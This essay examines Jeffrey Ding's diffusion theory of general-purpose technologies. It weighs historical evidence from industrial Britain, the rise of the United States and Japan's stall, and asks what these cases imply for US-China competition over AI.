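# Britain, steam and general-purpose technologies: what past shifts of power among nations predict about AI

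## How a new technology is supposed to change the ranking of great powers

Britain became the world's leading industrial power in the early nineteenth century, as steam engines and mechanised factories spread. The United States had overtaken it by the early twentieth century. Historians and political scientists use these two episodes to study which country gains when a technology transforms the economy. Policy analysts now ask the same question about artificial intelligence (AI), usually about the United States and China.

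For *AI and Geopolitics*, a report from the American policy research institute RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) talked with technologists, policymakers and scholars about four scenarios for the control of AI. The consensus was that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI. Pavel and colleagues added that China might still do better than the United States at building existing AI into its workflows, weapons and systems. If both judgements are right, which country benefits depends on whether national power comes from making the breakthrough or from using it widely. The two main theories on the subject disagree about this.

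Others doubt that a race is the right picture. CSET's *National Power After AI* (2021), from a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised analyses in which AI makes each side's aircraft and businesses, say, 10 percent faster and stronger. It argued that AI will probably change how countries create power. RAND has since turned to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task humans can. Its *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) announced a report with eight scenarios for how such AI could affect the world order.

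Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied the industrial revolutions to explain how a new technology changes the ranking of great powers. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is the main statement of the view that wide use of a technology matters more than inventing it, and much of the current debate is about whether he is right.

### From technology to power

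The usual starting point is a causal chain from historian Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). New technology makes some economies grow faster than others. Over decades, these differences in growth shift the economic balance between countries, which in turn shifts the military and political balance.

Ding tests only the first link, from technology to economic leadership. Ding seeks to explain economic power transitions, in which a different great power takes the lead in productivity and holds it for decades. Productivity here mainly means total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Because a country can be rich and efficient without being a great power, as Switzerland is, Ding compares productivity only among large economies.

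The later links need their own evidence. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy*, contains reviews of Ding's book and his reply. Two of the reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, point out that countries that spread a technology well do not always become dominant powers. They also ask whether the causation might run the other way, with wars and geopolitical ambitions pushing governments to spread technology. So even a correct forecast of which country will lead in productivity would not be enough to predict which will lead the world.

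### The leading-sector account

The older theory focuses on leading sectors, which are new, fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles in the 1780s, that arise from a recent invention. In *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), the political scientists George Modelski and William Thompson traced successive leading sectors over about a thousand years. They argued that the country where a new cluster of these industries first became established gained the economic lead, and that global political leadership tended to follow.

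The economist Raymond Vernon's "product cycle" (1966) offers a reason why a country might profit so much from being first with a new technology. Firms in a rich country launch a new product because they are close to wealthy customers and skilled engineers. For some years no one abroad can make it, so these firms export it at prices well above cost. Then the design becomes standardized, foreign firms learn the technique, production moves to wherever it is cheapest, and the extra profit disappears. Robert Gilpin, a scholar of international relations, applied the idea to states. In his account, the inventing country earns monopoly profits early and can spend them on further research or its armed forces. As the technology spreads abroad, the country's lead erodes unless it is also first with the next one.

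This account is coherent, and it implies that a government should invent first and keep the technique at home for as long as possible. It also explains why countries lose their lead, which a theory of national genius would not.

This account requires the analyst to know which industry matters most. Daniel Drezner, another of the roundtable's reviewers, attributes part of the confusion in forecasts about China to this problem. Some writers look at China's dominance of green technology and see a rising power, while others look at American strength in chip design and quantum computing and see little change. Ding also complains that the account fails to explain how invention in a few industries becomes sustained growth in the whole economy, as Wellisz (2024) reports in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review in the International Monetary Fund's magazine.

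A defender of the leading-sector theory could cite the economist Albert Hirschman, who urged investment in industries with strong links to their suppliers and customers because techniques spread through those links. Wei and Solingen cite Hirschman as a forerunner of Ding, which seems fair. But arguing that an industry matters because of its effects on other industries brings the leading-sector theory much closer to Ding's.

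### Diffusion theory

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into ordinary use across firms and industries. In his diffusion theory, Ding argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its own economy gains economic leadership, even if another country invented it.

The term "general-purpose technology" comes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who gave it three defining features in 1995. Such a technology keeps improving for a long time, can be used in most of the economy, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it, which in turn make it more valuable. Electricity is the standard example. The electric motor became more useful once engineers had designed machines and factories around it.

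The third mark explains why the gains come late. A firm that buys the new technology and changes nothing else gets little from it. Someone first has to invent the complementary equipment, reorganise the work and train the staff, and each industry has to do this for itself. *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1996) presents a mathematical model in which each industry's adoption sets off a two-phase cycle. Resources first go into developing the complementary inputs, which holds output back, and growth follows once those inputs are ready. Industries adopt one after another, so the economy goes through a series of these cycles before a spell of sustained growth. Ding writes of "a protracted gestation period", by which he means decades, between the technology's appearance and the rise in productivity.

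Over the decades before a new technology produces its large gains, foreign engineers read the patents, buy the machines and hire the experts. By the time the gains arrive, every great power knows about the technology and the inventing country has lost most of its head start. But countries still differ in how many of their ordinary firms can use it.

That ability depends on skill infrastructure, by which Ding means the schools, training, professional societies and standards that widen the pool of people able to apply a general-purpose technology. A few brilliant researchers can advance the technology, but a brewery or a small machine shop needs a competent engineer who has learned the technique in a standard form and can adapt it to the job. With enough such engineers, productivity rises a little in many industries at once, and the country's average productivity pulls ahead of its rivals'.

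Skill infrastructure is also the least precise part of the theory. Wei and Solingen want the theory to state in advance which arrangements work, since otherwise one can declare a country's institutions good simply because a technology spread there. In the roundtable, Ding concedes that the book does not specify this. He says the form has changed over time, from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes to degrees in computer science, while the function of broadening and systematising engineering knowledge has stayed the same. He suggests that decentralised education systems may respond faster to new demands for skills, but leaves the idea for others to test. This is a problem for forecasters, who can count engineers but will find it much harder to predict whether a new kind of course or college will spread engineering knowledge as mechanics' institutes did.

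| | Leading-sector account | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Early, while few countries can make the product | Late, often decades after the invention |
| Source of the advantage | Inventing first and holding a monopoly | Spreading the technology faster and further than rivals |
| Breadth of growth | A few new industries | Many industries, old ones included |
| Institutions needed | Advanced research, elite experts, protection of secrets | Broad technical training, professional societies, common standards |

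A technology that modestly improves much of an economy can raise national productivity more than one that greatly improves a single industry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries start with equal productivity. In the first, an industry that makes up a tenth of the economy becomes 40% more productive and nothing else changes. In the second, a technology makes half of the economy 20% more productive. Weighting each gain by its share of the economy gives 0.10 × 40% = 4% for the first country and 0.50 × 20% = 10% for the second. To match the second country, the first country's industry would have to double its productivity. Over thirty years, the gains come to about 0.13% and 0.32% a year. Nobody would notice that gap in one year's statistics, but by the end of the period the second country is almost 6% more productive than the first.

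This calculation holds the industries' shares of the economy fixed, and a leading-sector theorist would object that booming industries grow. If the first country's industry grew to a quarter of its economy, its gain would also be about 10%. The arithmetic alone therefore cannot settle the dispute, which depends a good deal on how large the famous industries actually became.

The example also treats each gain as happening once. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inventions like the light bulb from general-purpose technologies like the dynamo. The light bulb permanently raised output per hour, but growth returned to its old rate once everyone had one. A general-purpose technology raises growth for longer because it keeps leading to new inventions. If the second country's 20% gain is only the first of several, the example understates that country's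 advantage.

### Recognising a general-purpose technology in advance

This helps a forecaster only if someone can identify general-purpose technologies before their effects are known. Drezner's main objection is that nobody can. Without a way to do so, he writes, Ding's contrast between these technologies and leading sectors is "a distinction without a difference". Everyone agrees that electricity was general-purpose because its effects are now known. If green technology ends up more widely used than AI, a country that has built its institutions around AI may have built the wrong ones.

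Ding replies that perfect forecasts are impossible, but that researchers can measure the marks of a general-purpose technology while it is still young. He cites Petralia's *Mapping General Purpose Technologies with Patent Data* (2020) as an example. Petralia measures improvement by how fast patenting in a technology grows. To measure range of use, Petralia uses an algorithm that searches all patents for the technology's characteristic vocabulary, then counts the kinds of product and process in which it appears. To measure links with other technologies, Petralia counts how often a single patent combines claims from different fields.

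The indicator works for electrical technology in the early twentieth century and for computers and communications later on. This is encouraging, but these are the cases everyone already accepts. Testing the indicator on famous successes can't show how often a technology scored well and then had little effect, which a forecaster would also want to know.

*Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on AI, using US patents from 1990 to 2019. Hötte and colleagues tried four definitions of an AI patent because researchers disagree about which patents count. One definition used keywords, one used citations of scientific papers, and two came from patent offices. The number of AI patents grew by an average of 12 to 15% a year, depending on the definition. They measured breadth with an index that is 0 when all the later patents citing a group come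 from one field and 0.875 when the citing patents are spread equally across eight fields. The AI groups scored between 0.73 and 0.81. They conclude that the results under all four definitions are consistent with AI being a general-purpose technology.

The four definitions hardly overlap, however. Of the roughly 732,000 patents that count as AI under at least one definition, only 10,062, or 1.37%, count under all four. Getting the same result from four rather different collections of patents may mean that the result is robust, or equally that the test is easy to pass. Biochemistry, nanotechnology and climate technology also scored high on breadth, and climate technology is more or less Drezner's own example. AI patents grew faster than those of most rival candidates, which is some evidence in AI's favour, but the measure does not single out one technology.

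Those patents also predate the current generation of AI systems. The OECD's *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (2025) reviews the early evidence and concludes that generative AI appears to show all three marks. According to PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*, a trade-press report on that work, generative AI patents from 2000 to 2023 covered more than twenty-one areas of application. Software led with 32,780, followed by life and medical sciences with 5,994 and business solutions with 5,473; banking and finance had 1,420. The technology has a wide range of applications, but most of the patents are still in areas close to where it began.

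Patents are awkward evidence for diffusion theory, because a patent records an invention and the theory's central claim is that inventions are a poor guide to who benefits. Patents from many fields show that a technology could spread widely, but not that hospitals or small manufacturers are using it. Job advertisements are better evidence of use, since an employer who advertises for a skill intends to apply it. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) used job advertisements to compare emerging technologies in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* and rated machine learning, together with related data science, as relatively likely to qualify as a general-purpose technology.

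Drezner's objection is much weaker for AI, which scored well in both patents and job advertisements before generative AI came into wide use. The objection still applies to the theory in general, because a government choosing among several promising technologies would find more than one that scores well. A high score also doesn't show which country will gain. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026), a study of patents from 1980 to 2019, found that AI was increasingly entering other fields through applications such as robots, and that the long-run relationship between AI and robot patents differed substantially between countries.

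## What made Britain the leading industrial power, and why it lost the lead

Steam power, which appears on almost every list of general-purpose technologies, probably did not make Britain the leading industrial power. James Watt patented his improved engine there in 1769, but steam was still used too little to have much effect on national productivity when Britain pulled ahead of its rivals in the first decades of the nineteenth century.

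### How much steam added, and when

The best evidence for this comes from growth accounting, a method that divides economic growth into the parts due to labour, to each kind of capital and to productivity. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, applied it to Britain from 1760 to 1910. Steam could raise output per worker in two ways. Employers could install more steam capital for each worker, or steam power and rail transport could become cheaper to supply. Crafts added the two effects together:

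steam's contribution to growth = (s × k) + (γ × a)

Here k is the yearly growth of steam capital per worker, and s is the share of national income that its owners earn. For the activity itself, a is the yearly growth of total factor productivity, and γ is its output as a share of the economy's output.

Between 1850 and 1870, railways added about 0.26 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker. Railway capital per worker grew by 5.9% a year and railway profits made up 2.1% of national income, so growth in capital per worker contributed 0.021 × 5.9 = 0.12 percentage points. Railway productivity grew by 3.5% a year and the railways' output share was 4%, so productivity growth contributed 0.04 × 3.5 = 0.14 percentage points.

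Crafts calculated the second term for the engines in mines and mills from what users saved as steam became cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. A saving of £3.9 on each of 9.659 million horsepower comes to about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over forty years, that is 0.05 percentage points a year.

The table gives his totals, in percentage points a year.

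| Period | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Between 1800 and 1830, steam made the average British worker about 0.6% more productive in total. Its contribution to productivity growth later peaked at 0.38 percentage points a year, well below the 0.68 points a year that computing and communications added in the United States between 1974 and 1990. Crafts's *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004) puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's engine, whereas the working paper version put the delay at about 80 years.

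The main reason for the delay was cost. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and for many purposes a water wheel worked just as well. High-pressure engines burned far less coal, but they needed better boilers, and textile mills could not run them economically until the 1840s. By 1870 the yearly cost per horsepower had fallen to £8. Even then, mining and cotton used almost half of Britain's steam power.

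Growth accounting can miss indirect effects, such as machines that people invent only because steam can drive them. Crafts thinks these effects were negligible before 1850, because inventors had developed the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power. He thinks the effects may have been much larger after that. If so, including them would mean that steam had its main effect even later.

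### Cotton against iron

Ding accepts this chronology and argues that the general-purpose technology of the period was mechanisation with iron machinery. Henry Cort's puddling process of 1784 made wrought iron cheap, and new machine tools could cut iron parts accurately. In the ChinaTalk interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding calls the gradual spread of iron machine-making through the whole economy "the real driver" of Britain's lead over France and the Netherlands. Leading-sector theorists usually point to cotton textiles instead. Ding tests the two explanations against each other for 1780–1840.

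The explanation for Britain's lead depends partly on when it began. In 1760 income per head was about 35% higher in the Netherlands than in Britain. Britain first passed the Dutch in 1808, and by 1840 it was about 10% ahead of them and 75% ahead of France. Productivity also grew slowly. Crafts (2020) estimates in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* that output per worker was only 15.9% higher in 1820 than in 1770.

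The strongest figures for an earlier British lead are Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per head, which put Britain at 16 and France at 9 in 1800. Ding replies that this gap is within Bairoch's margin of error of 25 to 30%. This is only just true, since the real British figure would have to be 28% below the estimate and the real French figure 28% above it for the two to be equal.

If Britain's surge came after 1815, cotton seems to have peaked too early to explain it. Cotton's growth slowed from the 1780s, while the growth of British industry as a whole rose from 2% a year to a peak of 3.8% by 1825. Iron's growth also rose over those decades. But cotton could still have added more to total growth even as it slowed, because its share of industrial production rose from 1% in 1770 to 8% in 1815. With eight times the share, it could add as much at an eighth of the growth rate. Iron's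 growth did not peak until the 1840s, which is rather late to explain a surge in the 1820s.

Ding's argument about exports is stronger. Between 1800 and 1860 cotton accounted for 43% of the growth in the value of British exports but only 8% of the growth in national income, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that monopoly profits on cotton sold abroad drove the whole economy's growth. Iron exports could not have done so either, since iron's share of manufactured exports fell from 11% in the mid-1790s to 2% twenty years later. Watt's firm sold only 110 steam engines abroad between 1775 and 1825.

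Cotton and trade were still important. Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor (2008), in *Made in America*, modelled the British economy and the rest of the world in 1760 and 1850. They concluded that trade was vital to the progress of the Industrial Revolution because it let Britain export its rapidly expanding textile output. Cotton also looks more important when judged by its contribution to productivity, which Ding's theory is meant to explain. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey credited cotton with 15% of British productivity growth between 1780 and 1860, and iron with 2%.

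The argument therefore depends on how other industries used iron. In an input-output table for Britain in 1841, which records what each of 17 industries bought from the others, metal manufacture and metal goods had the strongest combined links to suppliers and customers. Patents from 1711 to 1850 show a similar pattern. Textiles had the largest share of any industry, at 15%, but almost half of all patents involved mechanical technology.

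Neither result supports Ding as strongly as it seems to. The table shows who traded with whom in a single year, after Britain had already taken the lead, and a strong link doesn't prove a gain in productivity. The mechanical half of the patents presumably includes a good part of the cotton industry's own inventions, such as new spinning machines.

Scholars also disagree about how widespread progress was. On McCloskey's figures, 56% of productivity growth came from agriculture and from industries outside the famous modernising ones. Crafts, in a 1985 book, put the share at 27%. Ding points out that Crafts had lowered the estimate of total growth but left the famous industries' gains unchanged, so the remainder shrank automatically. Crafts later conceded that there may have been more progress elsewhere than he had allowed for.

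Iron machinery probably spread through many British industries, and cotton's export profits probably did not produce Britain's lead. But a proper comparison with France is missing. Reliable figures on how widely each country used iron machinery are scarce, and Ding relies heavily on the impressions of travellers and engineers.

### Who trained the mechanics

French engineers could obtain a famous British machine fairly easily. In Ding's account, they had more trouble spreading ordinary good practice, because France had too few people who could fit, repair and adapt iron machinery. Ralf Meisenzahl and Joel Mokyr compiled records of 759 such people in Britain, including "tweakers", who improved other people's inventions, and "implementers", who installed them and kept them running.

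Ding finds Britain's advantage in its less elite institutions, such as the mechanics' institutes, which taught science and engineering to working men. By 1850 there were around 700 of them. Including other societies that spread technical knowledge, Britain had about 1,020 associations with some 200,000 members. France had better elite schools. The École polytechnique, founded in 1794, trained excellent engineers, but until the mid-1830s only a third of its graduates went into the private sector. England had just two universities before 1826, and they did little for industry. Of 498 applied scientists and engineers born between 1700 and 1850, 329 had no university education.

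Ding uses these numbers to explain an upswing that began after 1815, but many of the institutes and engineering societies date from the 1820s. Those could have helped to spread machinery in the 1830s, but they could not have trained the men who built the machines of 1815.

Apprenticeship is a better candidate. Mokyr (2021), in *‘The Holy Land of Industrialism’*, calls it the chief source of technical skill in the period. His best evidence is that continental employers were recruiting British artisans well before the factories appeared. The Englishman John Holker, whom France made an inspector general of manufactures in 1756, sent the French government a detailed plan for luring British workers to France. Inventions crossed the Channel in both directions. The French chemist Claude Berthollet discovered how to bleach cloth with chlorine, and Scottish chemists spent fourteen years turning the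 discovery into a commercial product.

Apprenticeship fits Ding's emphasis on practical skill, and he mentions its flexibility in Britain as a possible deeper cause of Britain's advantage. It fits the rest of his theory less well. Ding expects institutions to adapt after a new general-purpose technology creates demand for skills, but in Britain much of the skill came first. Mokyr also describes the best artisans as an elite of perhaps 2% of the labour force, so the quality of Britain's top mechanics may have mattered as much as the number of skilled workers.

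In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020) tested the skills argument across the 41 counties of England. To estimate how much mechanical skill each county had before its factories grew, they used the 1851 census to calculate what share of the men aged 60 or over born there were mechanics or toolmakers. Most of these men would have started their apprenticeships in the late 1790s. Skill, low wages in the 1760s and access to markets together explained 70% of the variation between counties in the share of men working in textiles in 1831. A county with a 1% larger supply of skilled men had about 2% more of its male workforce in textiles.

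To allow for the possibility that the mills attracted the mechanics, Kelly and colleagues used the price of a watchmaking apprenticeship in the mid-eighteenth century as an indicator of early skill, reasoning that training was cheaper where there were many metalworkers. The estimated effects stayed the same. Skill and low wages did little to explain the location of shoemaking, food processing and woodworking, where technology was hardly changing, as one would expect if skill mattered because of the new machines. The final article, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), reports the same pattern of low wages and high mechanical skill.

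This is good evidence that skill mattered, though comparing English counties can't show why Britain beat France. It also fits poorly with Ding's argument, because skill predicts growth in textiles, the industry he wants to play down. Cotton and iron machinery may not be separate explanations, since in Manchester, at least, the leading sector helped the general-purpose technology develop. Textile machines needed large numbers of iron parts, and by the 1820s this demand had made Manchester the world centre of machine-tool development. The city later built locomotives too.

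### Wages, coal and war

The economic historian Robert Allen attributes Britain's early start to prices. British labour was expensive and British coal was cheap, so a machine that replaced workers with fuel could pay for itself in Britain but lose money in France. Inventors therefore had more reason to develop such machines in Britain. On this view, a shortage of skills abroad was secondary, since French manufacturers had little reason to want the machines.

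Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2015), in *Roots of the Industrial Revolution*, presented an early version of the county results as evidence against this view. Industry grew in the low-wage north of England and declined in the better-paid south, and being near coal made little difference. In the 2020 version, a county with wages 1% higher had about 6% fewer of its men in textiles.

Allen can partly defend his argument because it compares countries, and wages in Lancashire could be low by London standards and still high by French ones. But Kelly and colleagues contend that English workers also got more done than French workers, that unskilled labour was no cheaper in France once one adjusts for this, and that highly skilled labour was considerably cheaper in England. If they are right, Allen's wage argument is weak at the national level too.

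Coal still helps explain Britain's industrial lead because it was a cheap source of heat. Early textile machinery made little use of steam, which fits what Crafts found about the cost of steam power. But cheap heat allowed Britain, over several centuries, to build up an unusual range of metalworking trades. Kelly and colleagues regard this as vital. The mechanics whom Ding and Mokyr emphasise learned their skills partly in industries that needed cheap coal, so a country without it could not easily have trained them.

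War is another possible cause. The British government used 17% of the country's iron output for military purposes in 1805. Ding answers that the wars should have had little effect on the gap between Britain and France, because France was fighting in them too. That assumes the wars affected both economies in the same way, which seems doubtful. Britain's large navy bought iron cannon and enormous wrought-iron anchors, whereas a continental army bought brass field guns.

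### How the United States overtook Britain

German firms led the new science-based industries of the late nineteenth century, especially synthetic dyes, where they made more than four-fifths of the world's output by 1913. Yet the United States overtook Britain in productivity, while Germany's income per head was still well below Britain's when the First World War began. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for Ding's side, because the older leading-sector theory implies that Germany's lead in those industries should have enabled it to overtake Britain.

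Ding attributes the American rise to machine tools. In the "American system", a factory passed each part through a series of machines that each performed one operation. The parts came out nearly uniform, so workers could assemble them with much less hand filing. Gun makers adopted the method early, followed by makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars. According to Ding, American firms used machine tools in almost every branch of manufacturing, although American machines were not the most advanced in the world.

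He again gives much of the credit to training. The Morrill Act of 1862 granted federal land to the states to pay for colleges that would teach agriculture and the mechanic arts. Along with technical high schools and engineering associations, these land-grant colleges increased the supply of mechanical engineers. The timing fits his explanation better than it did for the British institutes, because the colleges opened before specialised machine tools had spread through most of American industry. The colleges cannot explain where the tools came from, since their development began in the 1830s.

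Britain seemed slow to modernise. *The decline and fall of Britain*, in Works in Progress, describes the view of the historian D. H. Aldcroft, who blamed "irrational" decisions by British firms. The firms were late to adopt ring spinning (a continuous way of making yarn), automatic looms and mechanical coal cutters, and they spent too little on laboratories.

Some of these decisions may have been sensible. The older spinning mule needed skilled operators, and Lancashire had plenty of them, so a British mill owner had less to gain from switching than an American did. If so, a large supply of skilled workers can slow the spread of a new machine as well as speed it up, which diffusion theory doesn't really allow for. Other scholars argue that America's natural resources made heavily mechanized methods more attractive there than in Britain.

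The economic historian Stephen Broadberry's work raises a harder problem for Ding. American manufacturing workers were already more productive than British ones in the early nineteenth century, long before the United States led in overall productivity. Broadberry argues that the United States later overtook Britain mainly because American workers moved out of farming and productivity rose in services. Machine tools may well have kept American factories ahead, but if Broadberry is right, the United States took the overall lead largely because of changes outside the factories.

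Electricity spread too late to explain why the United States overtook Britain. Crafts, citing the economic historian Paul David, puts its major boost to American growth about forty years after the first commercial power stations opened around 1880. In 1900 electric motors supplied only about a twentieth of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not pass half until around 1920. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came once engineers gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the factory to suit the work. By then the United States had been ahead of Britain for perhaps twenty years.

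## What the history predicts for the United States and China

In the 1980s many American policymakers expected Japan to become the world's leading economy, because its firms dominated new industries such as consumer electronics and semiconductors. In a late-1980s poll that Ding cites in the ChinaTalk interview, more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet threat. Wellisz compares that fear with today's rivalry with China over AI. Japan never overtook the United States, and Ding thinks the reason is directly relevant to China's prospects.

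### Why Japan fell short

The case for Japan looked good at the time. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding 2021), the doctoral thesis that preceded Ding's book, gives the figures. Japanese firms held 76% of the world market for DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. Between 1984 and 1990, American firms lost market share in 35 of 37 categories of electronics. In 1990, Japan's share of world computer production passed the American share. That year William Thompson, one of the leading-sector theorists, named Japan as the main challenger to American leadership, partly because its leading industries had been growing faster since 1960.

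Japan's total factor productivity rose from half the American level in 1955 to 95% of it in 1991. It then grew by only 0.2% a year through the 1990s, and by 2009 it had fallen to 83% of the American level. This is a problem for the leading-sector theory, because Japan met the theory's conditions and one of its main proponents had already made the forecast.

Ding's explanation is that Japan made computers well but was slow to use them. Productivity accelerated about as much in Japan as in the United States in the industries that produced information technology, but the two countries differed in the industries that bought it, above all services. In the United States, services that used the technology heavily added just over 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the early 1990s, and more than 1.2 points in the second half of the decade. In Japan, their contribution fell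 from just over 0.6 points to under 0.2. South Korea, which was behind Japan in inventing computer systems, overtook it in using computers during the 1990s.

Ding traces Japan's slow uptake to a shortage of software engineers. The University of Tokyo set up a separate computer science department in 1991, 26 years after Stanford. American universities awarded more than three times as many undergraduate computer science degrees in 1989 as in 1979. In 1995, 68% more new graduates and immigrants entered computing jobs in the United States than in Japan, and in 2001 nearly three times as many did. The engineer counts that worried Americans in the 1980s, which put Japan ahead, left out programmers and systems analysts.

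Immigrants were an important part of that inflow, so the American advantage came from openness to immigration as well as from good universities. Replying in the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Ding calls turning away Chinese students, who add to the supply of American AI engineers, self-destructive. A forecast based on the Japanese case therefore depends on an immigration policy that the United States could change.

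How much does this case prove? Ding is careful here. He treats Japan mainly as evidence against the leading-sector theory and claims only muted support for his own, since a country can fail to take the lead for many reasons. He accepts that fiscal and monetary policy played a part in Japan's stagnation. There is also a problem of timing. By his account Japan started to get the benefits of computing after 2000, at least five years late. If lateness were the whole explanation, Japan should have regained much of the lost ground by 2009, but it was further behind than in 1991. (2009 was a recession year, which may exaggerate the gap.)

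Some leading-sector theorists defend their theory by arguing that the decisive industry of the 1990s was software and chip design, where Microsoft and Intel dominated, so the United States did lead in the sector that mattered. But this defence changes the key industry after the result was known. It also fails to explain why so much of the American gain came in services that merely used the software.

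The book's statistical chapter extends the argument about software engineers and computer use to countries beyond the great powers. This is useful because one failed challenger is a small sample. But the chapter covers only the step from training engineers to using computers, and a country can use computers widely without leading in productivity.

### Population and productivity

David Kang, a scholar of international relations and another of the roundtable's reviewers, thinks Japan was simply too small. He says it had about a third of the American population in the 1990s, so the average Japanese would have had to produce three times as much as the average American for the two economies to be equal. Ding puts the ratio at about half, which is closer. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so Kang calculates that it needs only 25% of American output per head to catch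 up.

Ding replies that power depends on size and efficiency together. He cites the political scientist Michael Beckley, who multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per head. Ding says that Japan, at its peak, had 71% of American GDP and 85% of American GDP per head, so it scored 0.71 × 0.85 = 0.60 relative to the United States. A China that had just reached Kang's threshold would score 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, much further behind the United States than Japan was.

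Ding's two figures for Japan are inconsistent, however. A country with half the American population and 85% of American output per head has an economy about 43% as large, not 71%. The 71% figure probably converts yen into dollars at market exchange rates, while the 85% figure adjusts for the cost of living. The table shows that this choice makes a large difference. Its last two rows use the cost-of-living adjustment throughout, with rounded populations and, for China, the 30% of American output per head that Ding's thesis gives for 2018.

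| | GDP (US = 1) | GDP per head (US = 1) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan at its peak, Ding's figures | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| China at Kang's threshold | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Japan at its peak, adjusted for prices | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| China in 2018, adjusted for prices | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

By the adjusted measure, China had already matched Japan's peak by 2018. Population also matters more than Ding's reply suggests in Beckley's measure, which multiplies total output by output per head. China would match the United States with half the American output per head, because its economy would then be twice as large (2 × 0.5 = 1). Japan would have needed output per head 41% above the American level. Kang therefore seems right that China has a way to become the leading power that Japan never had.

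Ding could better reply that his theory is about productivity, where population doesn't help. China is much further behind in productivity than earlier challengers were. American total factor productivity was 95% of the British level in 1870, and Japan's was 63% of the American level in 1960. China's never exceeded 43% of the American level between 2000 and 2017. Kang points out that productivity accounted for 78% of the growth in China's output per head from 1978 to 2007, but productivity growth slowed from 2.8% a year in the decade before the global financial crisis to 0.7% in the decade after it.

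From 1960 to 1991, Japan's productivity grew about 1.3 percentage points a year faster than that of the United States. At that pace China, starting from 43% of the American level, would need a little over sixty years to catch up. Crafts's figure for what computing and communications once added to American productivity growth is 0.68 points a year. If AI let China gain only that much on the United States each year, and nothing else changed, catching up would take more than a century. So even if China spreads AI better than the United States does, it will not lead in productivity for a long time, unless AI adds far more to growth than computers did. It could still become the more powerful country through its size, the route Kang describes.

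### Ding's forecast

Ding expects the United States to do better at spreading AI anyway. He argues that China's chances depend less on famous researchers like Andrew Ng, whose move from Google to the Chinese company Baidu in 2014 set off a discussion of China's growing talent, than on how many people it has like Yuan Wenkai. Yuan, a former tally clerk from an ordinary vocational school, became an automation manager and raised a warehouse's sorting capacity by 20,000 orders an hour. Ding argues that the United States is better placed to train such people.

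His evidence comes from the thesis and from his testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023). For the last two rows of the table, he sorted the measures in the Global Innovation Index, a yearly ranking of countries, into those that reflect invention and those that reflect diffusion.

| Indicator | Date | United States | China |
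|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' adoption of cloud computing | 2018 | over 85% | less than half the US rate |
| World rank in robots per manufacturing worker | 2018 | 8th | 20th |
| AI papers written jointly by university and company researchers | 2015–19 | most in the world | less than half the US number |
| Universities that meet a minimum standard for teaching AI | 2020–21 | 159 | 29 |
| Average world rank on invention | 2020 | 11.9 | 13.8 |
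| Average world rank on diffusion | 2020 | 26.9 | 47.2 |

In the last two rows, China was almost level with the United States in invention but about twenty places behind in diffusion. Ding calls this a "diffusion deficit" and compares China with the Soviet Union, which trained many scientists and spent heavily on research but was slow to put new techniques to use. He grants that China has spread some technologies very quickly, including mobile payments and high-speed rail, but regards them as exceptions.

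Most of these numbers predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and some will be out of date by now. China installed 154,000 industrial robots in 2018, more than the United States and Japan combined, so its low rank that year reflected its large manufacturing workforce rather than a reluctance to buy robots.

More seriously, the university count measures research, which Ding argues is a poor guide to how many competent engineers a country has. A university meets his standard if it employs at least one researcher who has published at least one paper at a leading AI conference. A vocational school like Yuan's would not count. The numbers also vary, since in the ChinaTalk interview Ding gives about 400 American universities and 100 Chinese ones for what sounds like the same test. The United States is well ahead in both counts, by more than five to one in the first and about four to one in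 the interview.

Other writers have drawn different forecasts from the same history. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, compared AI with electricity in a 2018 book and argued that the age of discovery was giving way to an age of implementation, in which a large supply of sound engineers matters more than a few brilliant ones. That is close to Ding's theory, but Lee concluded that China would soon match or overtake the United States. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford scholars, concluded from the Japanese precedent that China would fail because it could not produce radical inventions. Ding agrees with them about the outcome and with Lee about the mechanism. A forecast therefore depends on what one believes about China's firms and engineers today, as well as on the precedents.

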